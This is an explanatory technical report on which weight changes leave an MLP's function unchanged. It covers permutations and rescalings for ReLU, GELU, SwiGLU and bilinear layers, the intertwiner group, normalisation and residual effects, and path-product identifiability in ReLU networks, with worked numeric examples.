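# Which weight changes leave an MLP's function unchanged: the symmetries of ReLU, GELU, SwiGLU, polynomial and bilinear layers

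## When do two different sets of MLP weights compute the same function?

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small neural network that multiplies its input by a matrix of learned numbers, the weights, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, have an MLP in every layer. The weights determine the function an MLP computes, but they can be changed in many ways without changing the output for any input. The number of ways depends largely on the nonlinear function.

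A *function-preserving change*, or *symmetry*, is a change to the weights that leaves the network's function the same. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts two networks as functionally equivalent only if they agree across the entire input domain. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) also describes looser symmetries, which preserve only the outputs on one batch of data or only the training loss. The strict definition is the useful one for working out what a weight means, because two networks that agree on a dataset may still differ on other inputs.

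### Two kinds of MLP

Let the input x be a vector with d entries, and let the hidden layer have n units. The ordinary two-layer MLP computes

f(x) = Σ_i a_i σ(w_i·x + b_i), with i running from 1 to n.

Hidden unit i, also called a neuron, has a vector w_i of d incoming weights, a bias b_i and an outgoing weight a_i. The number w_i·x + b_i is its *pre-activation*, and σ is the *activation function*. If the layer has a single output, each a_i is a number. In a transformer, the output and each a_i are vectors of width d. The same formula in matrix form is f(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b), where the w_i are the rows of W_in and the a_i are the columns of W_out. Many MLPs also add a constant vector at the end, which the formula omits because none of the weight changes below change it.

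The gated MLP computes

f(x) = Σ_i a_i σ(g_i·x)(u_i·x).

Each hidden unit now computes two linear functions of the input, applies the nonlinearity to one, and multiplies the results. The vectors g_i form the *gate* projection, the u_i form the *value* projection (most code calls it "up"), and the a_i form the *down* projection. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested these layers in a transformer without biases. They have three weight matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the hidden width from 3,072 to 2,048 at d = 768 to keep the number of weights at 4,718,592.

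Transformers also have symmetries outside the MLP's hidden layer, in attention and in the residual stream, the running vector that each block reads from and adds to. These are separate from the MLP's own symmetries. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) proves that the allowed changes of residual-stream coordinates leave the activations of the MLP's hidden units numerically identical. From here on, we therefore hold the input and output coordinates fixed and ask which changes in the hidden dimension alone leave the MLP's function unchanged.

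### The activation functions

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is max(0, z). GELU, the Gaussian error linear unit, is zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced it as the expected output of a unit that keeps its input z with probability Φ(z) and otherwise replaces it with zero. SiLU, also called Swish, uses the logistic function in place of Φ, which gives SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)).

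| z | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −0.046 | −0.238 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.954 | 1.762 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.996 | 2.858 |

ReLU, GELU and SiLU nearly agree for large positive or negative z. But tripling the input from 1 to 3, as in the rows for those values, triples only ReLU's output exactly. It multiplies GELU's output by about 3.56, from 0.841 to 2.996, and SiLU's by about 3.91.

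SwiGLU is the gated MLP with SiLU applied to the gate. The *bilinear layer* is the same MLP without the activation, so each hidden unit is (g_i·x)(u_i·x).

| gate g_i·x | value u_i·x | SwiGLU unit | bilinear unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.462 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.762 | 2 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.538 | −2 |

Swapping the gate and the value changes the function of a SwiGLU unit but not that of a bilinear one. The two layers are still closely related through Swish, z/(1 + e^(−βz)), where β is an adjustable constant and β = 1 gives SiLU. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) points out that Swish is close to ReLU when β is large and equals z/2 when β = 0, so at β = 0 SwiGLU computes half the output of a bilinear layer.

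The original transformer used ReLU, and BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 used GELU. SwiGLU is now the most common choice. *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among its users, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a newer model that uses it. Exceptions include Gemma, which applies GELU to the gate according to *Geometric Monomial (GEM)* (2026), and the NVIDIA model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which uses the square of ReLU.

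This report covers the bilinear layer because its weights can be analysed directly, without running data through the network. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) show in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* that this is possible because a single third-order tensor, a three-index array of numbers, expresses the whole layer. The bilinear layer also beat ReLU and GELU in Shazeer's comparison, with a log-perplexity on held-out text of 1.648 (lower is better), against 1.677 for ReLU and 1.679 for GELU. SwiGLU scored 1.636. Shazeer had no explanation for why the gated versions did better.

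### An example with two hidden units

Take d = 2 and n = 2, with these weights:

- unit 1: w_1 = (1, 1), b_1 = −2, a_1 = 3
- unit 2: w_2 = (2, −2), b_2 = 0, a_2 = 2

At the input x = (2, 1) the pre-activations are 1 and 2. With ReLU the output is 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7.

If we swap the two units, including their outgoing weights, the sum has the same two terms in the other order. If we then multiply the original unit 1's incoming weights and bias by 3 and divide its outgoing weight by 3, it has incoming weights (3, 3), bias −6 and outgoing weight 1. Its pre-activation at the same input is now 3.

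| weights | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 7 | 6.433 | 5.716 |
| after the swap | 7 | 6.433 | 5.716 |
| after the swap and the rescaling | 7 | 6.905 | 6.381 |

One input where the outputs differ is enough to show that the rescaling changed the GELU network's function. But the two GELU networks agree exactly at x = (2, 0), where the rescaled unit has pre-activation zero before and after, so agreement at one input doesn't prove that two networks compute the same function. For ReLU, the proof is an identity that holds for every c > 0 and every z: max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z). The factor c comes out of the nonlinearity, and the division by c cancels it. Functions with this property are *positively homogeneous* (of degree 1). The factor has to be positive, since max(0, −z) does not generally equal −max(0, z).

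Swapping two hidden units leaves the function unchanged for any activation σ, provided that every unit uses the same one. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) notes that this also holds for gated MLPs, as long as g_i, u_i and a_i move together. SwiGLU also allows rescaling, but only on the value branch. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) states that a GELU layer allows only permutations.

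### Groups and fibres

Both changes multiply the vector of original pre-activations, z = (z_1, z_2), by a matrix. The swap uses a *permutation matrix* P, which reorders the entries to give (z_2, z_1). Tripling the second entry uses the diagonal matrix D with diagonal entries 1 and 3. Swapping first and then tripling gives DPz = (z_2, 3z_1). The product DP is a *monomial matrix*, which means it has exactly one nonzero entry in each row and each column. The order matters because applying D before P gives PDz = (3z_2, z_1), which triples z_2 instead of z_1.

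A *group* is a set of changes that includes the change that does nothing, the reverse of each member, and the result of performing any two members in succession. (The textbook definition also requires associativity, which successive changes always satisfy.) The permutations of n hidden units form a group with n! members. This number is finite, though it has more than 9,000 digits for n = 3,072, and no permutation is a small adjustment of the weights. The diagonal matrices with positive entries also form a group, but their n scale factors can vary continuously. Rescaling can therefore change a ReLU layer's weights gradually without changing its function, whereas permuting the hidden units of a GELU layer only moves its weights between isolated points.

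Without an activation function, even more weight changes would leave the function unchanged. If f(x) = W_out W_in x, then replacing W_in with MW_in and W_out with W_out M⁻¹ preserves f for any invertible n × n matrix M. A nonlinearity rules out most of these matrices. The remaining ones are those that can be moved from before the nonlinearity to after it. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) calls them the *intertwiner group* of the activation.

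The *fibre* of a function is the set of all weight settings of one architecture that compute it. In the example, all three ReLU networks lie in one fibre. The first two GELU networks share a fibre, and the third lies in another. Applying a group of symmetries to one weight setting gives some or all of the fibre. If it gives all of it, the weights are *identifiable up to* that group, meaning that the function determines them except for the changes the group makes.

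Two ReLU networks can compute the same function even when no reordering or positive rescaling of units turns one into the other. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a unit with incoming weight zero, which outputs zero whether its bias is 0 or −1. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) handles such cases by judging each weight setting separately. It calls a setting identifiable if the only settings that compute the same function are its reorderings and rescalings. Another approach is to state results for *generic* weights, meaning all weights outside an exceptional set of measure zero. If weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 no incoming vector is exactly zero and, for d ≥ 2, no two point in exactly the same direction. But training is not a random draw, and pruning deliberately sets weights to zero, so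 whether a given trained network is generic has to be checked.

### What a symmetry can change

In the example ReLU network, the incoming weight vectors of units 1 and 2 have lengths 1.41 and 2.83, which suggests that unit 2 matters more. After the rescaling, the lengths are 4.24 and 2.83, which suggests that unit 1 does. The ranking by outgoing weight also reverses, because the weights change from 3 and 2 to 1 and 2. The function stays the same throughout, so neither ranking is a property of the function. In general, if a symmetry can change a number, we can't infer anything about what the network computes from that number alone.

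An *invariant* is a quantity that no symmetry of the stated kind changes. For a ReLU unit, the length of w_i times the size of a_i is an invariant. It equals 4.24 for unit 1 and 5.66 for unit 2, both before and after the change, because the factor of 3 cancels. Which quantities are invariant depends on the activation. In a GELU layer, rescaling a unit changes the function, and a permutation only reorders the list of incoming lengths, so the lengths themselves can be compared, though a longer vector may not mean a more important unit. A unit's index is arbitrary in every MLP. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* points out that when a method outputs the indices of a few "knowledge neurons", the list is meaningful only once a convention has fixed the order of the units.

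Two sets of weights that compute the same function can still be pruned differently. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, studied scores based on gradients, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Engineers use these scores to decide which parts of a network to delete. Kim applied the same kind of cancellation to attention. Multiplying a head's query weights by c and dividing its key weights by c leaves every prediction unchanged but rescales the gradients. In one ELECTRA model for classifying the sentiment of sentences, the rankings before and after this change led to deletion lists that differed in four of 22 heads. One pruned model kept 94.84% accuracy, while the other fell to 50.92%, about what guessing achieves on a two-way task.

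That result comes from the largest of 14 such audits, and Kim chose the scales. Unmodified models have milder imbalances. In the eight public checkpoints that Kim examined, scale factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to balance the paired matrices. But common compression steps routinely rescale weights, and a later step may then compute its scores from the rescaled weights. Kim also proves that independent rescalings can produce any ranking if the relevant gradients are nonzero, and the theorem covers the value and down weights of SwiGLU. Rescaling doesn't affect gradients with respect to the input, because the function alone determines them. In every audit, pruning decisions were identical before and after rescaling if the paired weights were balanced before scoring, or if components were scored by removing them and measuring how the output changed.

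## What is the intertwiner group of an activation function, and how is it computed?

Godfrey and colleagues define the intertwiner group of an activation σ by a single equation. An invertible n × n matrix A belongs to the group if some invertible matrix B satisfies

σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every vector x of n numbers,

where σ acts on each entry of a vector separately. Row i of this equation is

σ((Ax)_i) = b_i1 σ(x_1) + … + b_in σ(x_n).

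So A may mix the pre-activations only in ways that turn the new activations into weighted sums of the old ones. When the activation function is nonlinear, most matrices don't meet this condition.

The matrices that pass form a group. If A_1 passes with partner B_1 and A_2 with partner B_2, then A_1A_2 passes with B_1B_2, and the inverse of A_1 passes with the inverse of B_1. Membership depends only on σ and n, so every layer with that activation and width has the symmetries this group gives, whatever its weights. A layer with special weights can have more.

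### Finding B

B need not equal A, but A usually determines it. Let e_j be the vector with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. Then Ae_j is column j of A, and putting x = e_j into the definition gives σ(column j of A) = Bσ(e_j). Setting these columns side by side for all j gives σ(A) = Bσ(I), where σ now acts on every entry of a matrix and I is the identity matrix. If σ(I) is invertible, then

B = σ(A)σ(I)⁻¹.

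The matrix σ(I) has σ(1) on the diagonal and σ(0) everywhere else. Godfrey and colleagues show that it is invertible when σ(1) differs from both σ(0) and −(n − 1)σ(0). For ReLU, σ(I) = I, so B = σ(A). For the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), σ(I) has 0.731 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, and its inverse corrects for the 0.5s that σ produces from the zeros in A.

The condition requires the matrix σ(I) to be invertible, but σ itself need not be. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, restates the definition for "an invertible activation function" and then applies it to ReLU, which isn't invertible. The condition can also fail for a reasonable activation. The function sin(πx) is zero at both 0 and 1, so σ(I) is the zero matrix. Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2024), in *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks*, exclude such frequencies from their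 result on sine activations. The failure comes only from the choice of test vectors. With e_j/2 in place of e_j, the same argument gives B = σ(A/2).

The formula gives the only B that could work, but we still have to check that it does. For ReLU and the matrix A with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the formula gives B = A. At x = (1, −1), we have Ax = (0, −1), so σ(Ax) = (0, 0), but Bσ(x) = A(1, 0) = (1, 0). Since these differ, A is not in the group.

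### How the group acts on the weights

For a single MLP, a member A of the group changes the weights as follows:

- W_in becomes AW_in
- b becomes Ab
- W_out becomes W_out B⁻¹

The pre-activations are then A(W_in x + b), and the nonlinearity turns them into Bσ(W_in x + b). The factor B⁻¹ in the new output matrix cancels B, so the output is unchanged.

In a deeper network, each hidden layer i can have its own matrix A_i with partner B_i. The new weights are A_i W_i B_(i−1)⁻¹ and the new biases are A_i b_i, except that the first layer has no B⁻¹ factor and the last layer has no A factor. Layer 1 now outputs B_1h_1 instead of its original activations h_1. Layer 2's new weights include B_1⁻¹, which recovers h_1, and A_2, which makes the layer output B_2h_2. Layer 3 then cancels B_2 in the same way, and so on through the network, so the final output is unchanged even though every hidden vector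 may be different.

The output weights must receive B⁻¹, not A⁻¹. Suppose σ squares its input in the two-unit example network. At x = (2, 1) the pre-activations are 1 and 2, so the output is 3 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 11. Multiplying unit 2's incoming weights by −3 changes its pre-activation to −6 and its activation to 36. Dividing its outgoing weight by 9 restores the output, since 3 + 36 × 2/9 = 11. Dividing it by −3 instead would give −21.

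Godfrey and colleagues also tested this on a five-layer convolutional ReLU network, trained to about 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. They multiplied one layer's weights and biases either by a random member of the ReLU group or by a random orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection). They then froze the network up to that layer and trained the rest for another 50 epochs. The later layers can undo a member of the group exactly by learning the factor B⁻¹, but with probability 1 no matrix can undo a random orthogonal matrix for every input. Accuracy fell significantly less with members of the group than with orthogonal matrices. The experiment shows that ordinary training can find the compensation.

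### Why every member is monomial

The definition allows any invertible A, but for nearly every activation only monomial matrices qualify. Godfrey and colleagues prove this for activations that are differentiable except at finitely many points, which covers ReLU. Differentiating row i of the definition with respect to x_j gives

a_ij σ′((Ax)_i) = b_ij σ′(x_j).

The rest of the proof works with this one equation:

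1. A is invertible, so row i contains some nonzero entry a_ij.
2. Since σ is not constant, there is a value of x_j at which σ′(x_j) is not zero. Fix x_j there. The right-hand side is now a fixed number.
3. Suppose that row i has a second nonzero entry, a_ik. Changing x_k alone then moves (Ax)_i through every real number, while the right-hand side stays where it is. So σ′ has the same value everywhere, and the graph of σ is a straight line.
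4. If σ is not a straight line, each row of A therefore has exactly one nonzero entry. No two rows can have theirs in the same column, because some other column would then be all zeros and A would not be invertible. So A is monomial.

The same equation shows that b_ij = 0 wherever a_ij = 0, so B has its nonzero entries in the same places as A.

Godfrey and colleagues suspected that the proof doesn't need derivatives, and for continuous activations it doesn't. Pacini, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *A Characterization Theorem for Equivariant Networks with Point-wise Activations*, give an argument without them for the case B = A, and it carries over to other B. Suppose first that σ(0) = 0, and set every input except x_j and x_k to zero. Row i becomes

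σ(a_ij x_j + a_ik x_k) = b_ij σ(x_j) + b_ik σ(x_k).

Setting x_k = 0 as well shows that the first term on the right is σ(a_ij x_j), and likewise the second is σ(a_ik x_k). If a_ij and a_ik are both nonzero, a_ij x_j and a_ik x_k can be any two numbers u and v, so σ(u + v) = σ(u) + σ(v) for all u and v. A continuous function with this property is linear. If σ(0) is not zero, the same steps apply to σ(x) − σ(0), so σ is linear plus a constant.

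That last case shows an error in the original theorem, which assumes only that σ is "non-constant, non-linear". The function σ(x) = x + 1 is not linear, because it doesn't send 0 to 0, and its σ(I) is invertible. But σ(Ax) = Ax + **1**, where **1** is the vector of ones, and Bσ(x) = Bx + B**1**. These are equal for every x if B = A and A**1** = **1**, meaning each row of A sums to 1. The matrix with rows (2, −1) and (0.5, 0.5) satisfies this condition but is not monomial. The proof needs σ′ to vary, so the theorem should assume that σ is not affine (a linear function plus a constant). Pacini and colleagues include this assumption in their theorem, and pair affine functions with matrices whose rows sum to 1. The error doesn't affect any activation used in practice, since an MLP with an affine activation can only compute an affine function.

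### Solving for one unit

Write the monomial matrix A as PD, with P a permutation matrix and D a diagonal one. Permutations always belong to the group, so A belongs exactly when D does. For a diagonal D with entries λ_1, …, λ_n, the definition splits into n separate equations of the form

σ(λx) = μσ(x) for every number x, with λ and μ not zero.

The problem for n × n matrices thus reduces to a scalar equation. The group consists of all products PD in which each diagonal entry λ_i of D solves this equation for some μ_i, and B is the same product with each λ_i replaced by μ_i.

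Most activations take only a line or two:

- **ReLU.** Every λ > 0 works, with μ = λ. If λ is negative, then at x = −1 the left side is −λ, which is positive, and the right side is 0.
- **Leaky ReLU**, which equals x for positive x and sx for negative x. Every λ > 0 works again. If λ is negative, x = 1 gives μ = sλ and x = −1 gives λ = sμ. Together they require λ = s²λ, so s must be 1 or −1.
- **Sigmoid.** At x = 0 both σ(λx) and σ(x) equal 1/2, so μ = 1. Since the sigmoid never takes the same value twice, λ = 1.
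- **tanh.** As x grows, tanh(x) approaches 1 and tanh(λx) approaches 1 or −1, depending on the sign of λ. So μ is 1 or −1, and since tanh also never repeats a value, λ = μ.
- **Gaussian bump**, e^(−x²/2). At x = 0 both sides show that μ = 1, and then λ² = 1.
- **Powers**, x^k with k ≥ 2. Every nonzero λ works, with μ = λ^k.

The identity σ(x) = x is linear, so the theorem does not cover it. Using it is the same as having no activation function, and any invertible matrix is allowed.

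| activation | allowed λ | μ | intertwiner group |
|---|---|---|---|
| identity | any nonzero | λ | all invertible matrices |
| ReLU | positive | λ | monomial, positive entries |
| leaky ReLU, s not 1 or −1 | positive | λ | monomial, positive entries |
| absolute value | any nonzero | size of λ | all monomial matrices |
| ReLU to the power k | positive | λ^k | monomial, positive entries |
| x^k, k ≥ 2 | any nonzero | λ^k | all monomial matrices |
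| tanh, sine | 1 or −1 | λ | signed permutations |
| Gaussian bump | 1 or −1 | 1 | signed permutations |
| sigmoid | 1 | 1 | permutations |

(The "monomial" entries in the last column refer to the nonzero entries, and a signed permutation is a permutation matrix in which some of the 1s may be −1s.)

The row for the absolute value is leaky ReLU with slope s = −1 on negative inputs. The table by Godfrey and colleagues gives leaky ReLU the same group as ReLU for every s except 1, but −1 should be a second exception. Their calculation is correct for the small positive slopes it assumes. The row for powers of ReLU follows *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026), which shows that a positive diagonal matrix D comes out of such a nonlinearity as D^k. For example, with the squared ReLU, tripling a unit's incoming weights requires dividing its outgoing weights by 9.

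tanh and the Gaussian bump have the same group but different partners B, so they need different corrections. If we flip the sign of a tanh unit's incoming weights and bias, we must flip its outgoing weights too. For a Gaussian unit we must leave them alone.

Some later papers consider only matrices with B = A. *Monomial Matrix Group Equivariant Neural Functional Networks* (2024) defines the matrices "preserved by an activation" this way and uses "intertwiner group" as another name for them. The two definitions agree for ReLU, sine and tanh, the activations that paper studies, but for x² requiring B = A forces λ² = λ, which excludes every rescaling except λ = 1. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) also requires B = A and finds that GELU, SiLU and the sigmoid allow no rescaling except λ = 1, which remains true when B can differ from A. *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (2026) observes that the largest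 symmetry group of most widely used activations is discrete, without continuous scale factors like those of ReLU.

Even a discrete set of sign flips can matter in practice. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues built a network that takes another network's weights as input and respects their permutations and rescalings. In one test, it had to identify a clothing item from the weights of a small sine network that stored a picture of it. Their best model was right 80.8% of the time. Three earlier designs that respect only permutations scored between 68.0% and 68.9%, and training them on randomly rescaled copies raised this to between 70.2% and 72.0%. The designs differ in other ways, so the symmetry may not explain the whole gap. On CIFAR-10, the lead over the best earlier design was under three percentage points.

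### The same question in the design of networks

Researchers had found parts of the table before 2022, in separate lines of work. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues credit Hecht-Nielsen with discovering the permutation symmetries and Chen and colleagues with discovering the sign flips of tanh. Another line began with the design of networks for data that have symmetries. For example, a network may need to give the same answer when its input is permuted or reflected. One way to guarantee this is to let each transformation of the input act on every hidden layer by some matrix, and to make every layer respect that action. The activation then has to commute with these matrices, so the designer needs to know which matrices commute with which activations.

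Wood (1995), in *A model of adaptive invariance*, developed such networks and derived general conditions on their activation functions. Wood and Shawe-Taylor (1996), in *Representation Theory and Invariant Neural Networks*, showed how to build a network that is invariant under any given finite group of linear transformations. Pacini and colleagues credit them with the first classification of which matrix groups and pointwise activations are compatible, but note that it covers only finite groups and a restricted class of activations, and that it treats as distinct some cases that a change of coordinates would make the same.

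The matrix with rows (0, 2) and (1/2, 0), which swaps two coordinates while doubling one and halving the other, illustrates both of the last two limits. In the older classification, only functions linear on each side of zero commute with it, but Pacini and colleagues find a larger set of continuous functions that do. They also show that measuring the two coordinates in different units turns the matrix into a plain swap, which commutes with every pointwise activation.

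Their own theorem covers all continuous activations that are not affine. It pairs each family of activations with the largest group of matrices that commutes with all of them:

| activations | matrices |
|---|---|
| all continuous functions | permutations |
| odd functions | signed permutations |
| functions linear on each side of zero | monomial, positive entries |
| functions with σ(bx) = bσ(x) for one fixed b > 1 | monomial, entries that are powers of b |
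| odd functions with the same property | monomial, entries that are plus or minus powers of b |

The families in the last two rows are unusual. An example for b = 2 is the function that equals x(2 + sin(2π log₂ x)) for positive x and 0 otherwise. Doubling x doubles the output because it moves the sine through one full period, but tripling x does not triple the output. A layer with this activation would allow rescaling only by integer powers of 2, such as 4 or 1/2.

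The theorem gives the fuller classification, but it covers a narrower case than the intertwiner group because it requires B = A. It places the absolute value in the third row, with positive entries only, and x² in the first row, with permutations only, although both activations allow all monomial matrices as weight symmetries. Requiring B = A makes sense in network design, where one matrix has to describe how a transformation acts on a hidden layer both before and after the nonlinearity.

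The classification limits networks designed to respect rotations. Pacini and colleagues prove that if a network with pointwise activations respects all rotations of its input in this layer-by-layer way, rotating the input doesn't change its hidden activations. Up to a rescaling of coordinates, the matrices that can act on a hidden layer are signed permutations. There are only finitely many of these, so as the input rotates gradually from zero, the matrix can't change continuously and stays at the identity. Such a network can classify a rotated object, but it can't produce an output that rotates with the object.

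In *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) consider a trained network whose overall function respects some symmetry, whether or not anyone built that symmetry into its layers. They prove that if the weights are identifiable up to the intertwiner group, each layer must respect the symmetry too, and the symmetry acts on the hidden units through members of that group. For example, if a tanh network gives the same output for an image and its mirror image, then mirroring the input must permute the hidden units, possibly with sign flips. The theorem also allows for inactive and duplicate units, as long as the weights are identifiable once these are set aside. Other researchers have established identifiability for tanh, the sigmoid and some powers, but only partial results exist for ReLU.

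### Batch normalisation and residual connections

*Batch normalisation*, which the plain MLP formula leaves out, usually sits between a layer's weights and its activation. For each hidden unit, it subtracts the average pre-activation over a batch of examples, divides by the spread, multiplies by a learned gain and adds a learned shift. If we multiply a unit's incoming weights by 5, the average and the spread both grow by a factor of 5, so the normalised value stays the same and no later weights need to change. Godfrey and colleagues conclude that a ReLU unit with batch normalisation has two free positive scales instead of one. The first multiplies the incoming weights, and the normalisation cancels it. The second multiplies the gain and the shift, and dividing the outgoing weights by the same factor cancels it.

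The first of these scales does not depend on ReLU, because the normalisation removes it before the activation acts. A GELU or sigmoid unit with batch normalisation has it too, even though neither activation allows rescaling. For any activation, flipping the signs of both a unit's incoming weights and its gain also leaves the function unchanged. In practice, the rescaling preserves the function only approximately, because implementations add a small constant to the variance before dividing. A network that uses stored averages after training also needs those averages rescaled to match.

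*Layer normalisation* computes one average and one spread across all the coordinates of a vector. *Interfaces and Modules* notes that permuting the coordinates only permutes the output in the same way, provided the learned gains and shifts are permuted too. Rescaling a single coordinate, however, changes the shared average and spread, which alters all the other outputs. In a standard transformer this doesn't restrict the MLP's hidden units, because the normalisation is applied to the residual stream before the MLP.

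A *residual connection* adds a block's input to its output, so the stream changes from h to h + g(h), where g is the function the block computes. Suppose we change the stream's coordinates by a matrix A before the block, and the block writes its result in coordinates changed by A′. The sum is then Ah + A′g(h), which is generally a single change of coordinates applied to h + g(h) only if A = A′. Godfrey and colleagues therefore require one shared matrix for all the layers that residual connections join.

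This restriction does not apply to the hidden units inside a block. An MLP block computes g(h) = W_out σ(W_in h + b), and the network adds nothing from outside to the hidden vector σ(W_in h + b). The matrix A enters through W_in, and B⁻¹ in W_out cancels its effect before the network adds the block's output to the residual stream. Each block can therefore use any member of its intertwiner group, independently of the other blocks. A ReLU transformer with 12 layers and 3,072 hidden units per layer has 36,864 scale factors that can vary separately without changing its function.

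Residual connections cause a problem when a network is cut in the middle of a block, for instance to join its first half to the second half of another network. A matrix at the cut can convert the first network's hidden units into the second's. But the residual connection carries the stream around the cut, so if the two networks use different coordinates for their streams, the stream reaches the second network in the wrong coordinates.

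## What does positive rescaling leave identifiable in a ReLU network?

Positive rescaling multiplies a hidden ReLU unit's incoming weights w and bias b by some c > 0 and divides its outgoing weights a by c. To see what survives this change, write |w| for the length of w and take it out of the nonlinearity:

a·max(0, w·x + b) = |w|a · max(0, (w/|w|)·x + b/|w|).

The quantities w/|w|, b/|w| and |w|a on the right are all invariants. They also determine what the unit adds to the output at every input, so rescaling hides only the length |w|. Geometrically, they fix three things:

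- **The fold.** The unit switches on at the hyperplane w·x + b = 0, which is a straight line when there are two inputs. The slope of the output changes there, so we can call this hyperplane the unit's *fold*.
- **The active side.** The direction of w points to the side of the fold on which the unit is active.
- **The change of slope.** Beyond the fold, each unit of distance at right angles to it adds |w|a to the output.

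In the two-unit example, the fold of unit 1 is the line x_1 + x_2 = 2, and the unit is active above it. After tripling, the fold's equation is 3x_1 + 3x_2 = 6, which describes the same line.

### One hidden layer

We can read the folds and changes of slope from the function, but it can be harder to recover which side of a fold a unit is active on. Since max(0, −z) = max(0, z) − z, two units that face opposite ways along the same fold change the slope by the same amount and differ only by a linear function. If these linear functions sum to a constant across several units, we can reverse all of those units at once and adjust the output bias to keep the network's function unchanged.

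Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability*, give exact conditions for networks with one hidden layer. Some bounded set of inputs identifies the weights up to permutation and positive rescaling if and only if:

1. no two units have proportional (w, b), which would give them the same fold;
2. no group of units has products a_i w_i that sum to zero. (With several outputs, a_i w_i stands for the matrix of all products of an outgoing and an incoming weight.)

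In the two-unit example, (1, 1, −2) and (2, −2, 0) are not proportional, and the products (3, 3) and (4, −4) sum to (7, −1), so the weights are identifiable. The word "bounded" matters because the function |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) breaks the first condition, yet its values on the whole real line identify its two units.

Generic weights satisfy both conditions, so a ReLU MLP with one hidden layer, like those in the original transformer, generically has no symmetries beyond permutation and positive rescaling, provided we know its function on the whole input space. With d = 768 and n = 3,072, each hidden unit has 1,537 weights and biases, and rescaling leaves one number per unit undetermined. The function therefore depends on 4,718,592 numbers rather than 4,721,664.

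### Path products

In a deeper network, one unit's outgoing weights are incoming weights of the next layer. Rescaling a unit in the next layer then changes a, and rescaling a unit in the previous layer changes w, so |w|a is no longer invariant. The product of the weights along a path from an input to an output is still invariant, because rescaling a hidden unit on the path multiplies the weight entering it by c and the weight leaving it by 1/c. For the same reason, a hidden unit's bias times the weights along a path from that unit to an output is invariant.

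Take a network with one input x, two hidden layers of two units each, and one output y:

- p = max(0, x − 1)
- q = max(0, −x + 3)
- r = max(0, −2p + q − 3)
- s = max(0, p − q)
- y = 3r + s

| route | product |
|---|---|
| x → p → r → y | 1 × (−2) × 3 = −6 |
| x → p → s → y | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 |
| x → q → r → y | (−1) × 1 × 3 = −3 |
| x → q → s → y | (−1) × (−1) × 1 = 1 |
| bias of p → r → y | (−1) × (−2) × 3 = 6 |
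| bias of p → s → y | (−1) × 1 × 1 = −1 |
| bias of q → r → y | 3 × 1 × 3 = 9 |
| bias of q → s → y | 3 × (−1) × 1 = −3 |
| bias of r → y | (−3) × 3 = −9 |
| bias of s → y | 0 × 1 = 0 |

Rescaling p by 5 gives it incoming weight 5, bias −5 and outgoing weights −0.4 and 0.2. The first product is then 5 × (−0.4) × 3, which is still −6.

The output at any input is the sum of the path products for the routes whose units are all active, with the products for routes from x multiplied by x. At x = 4 only p and s are active, so the output is 1 × 4 − 1 + 0 = 3. As long as a small change of the weights doesn't switch any unit on or off at a given input, the output at that input is linear in the path products, but not in the weights.

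Stock and Gribonval collect the path products and output biases in one vector, which they call an *embedding* of the network. They prove that rescaling never changes this vector or the sign of any weight. Conversely, they prove that if every hidden unit in a network has at least one nonzero incoming weight and one nonzero outgoing weight, then any network with the same vector and the same weight signs is a positive rescaling of it.

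The proof of the converse takes the ratio of each nonzero weight in the second network to its counterpart in the first. These ratios are positive, and their logarithms sum to zero along every route of nonzero weights from input to output. Any such route from the input to a given hidden unit can be followed by any such route from that unit to the output, so all the routes from the unit to the output have the same sum. The logarithm of the unit's scale factor c is the negative of that sum.

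The condition on signs is necessary. If we multiply p's incoming weight, bias and outgoing weights by −1, every path product stays the same because the factors cancel. But p now computes max(0, 1 − x), so it is active on the other side of its fold, and the output at x = 4 drops from 3 to 0.

Path products can't vary independently. The example has 11, counting the output bias of zero, but each of the two that start at p's bias is −1 times the product that starts at x and follows the same path from p onward. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2022) prove in *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* that the possible vectors of path products form a smooth surface once we exclude units that obviously contribute nothing. The surface's dimension is the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units, which is 13 − 4 = 9 here.

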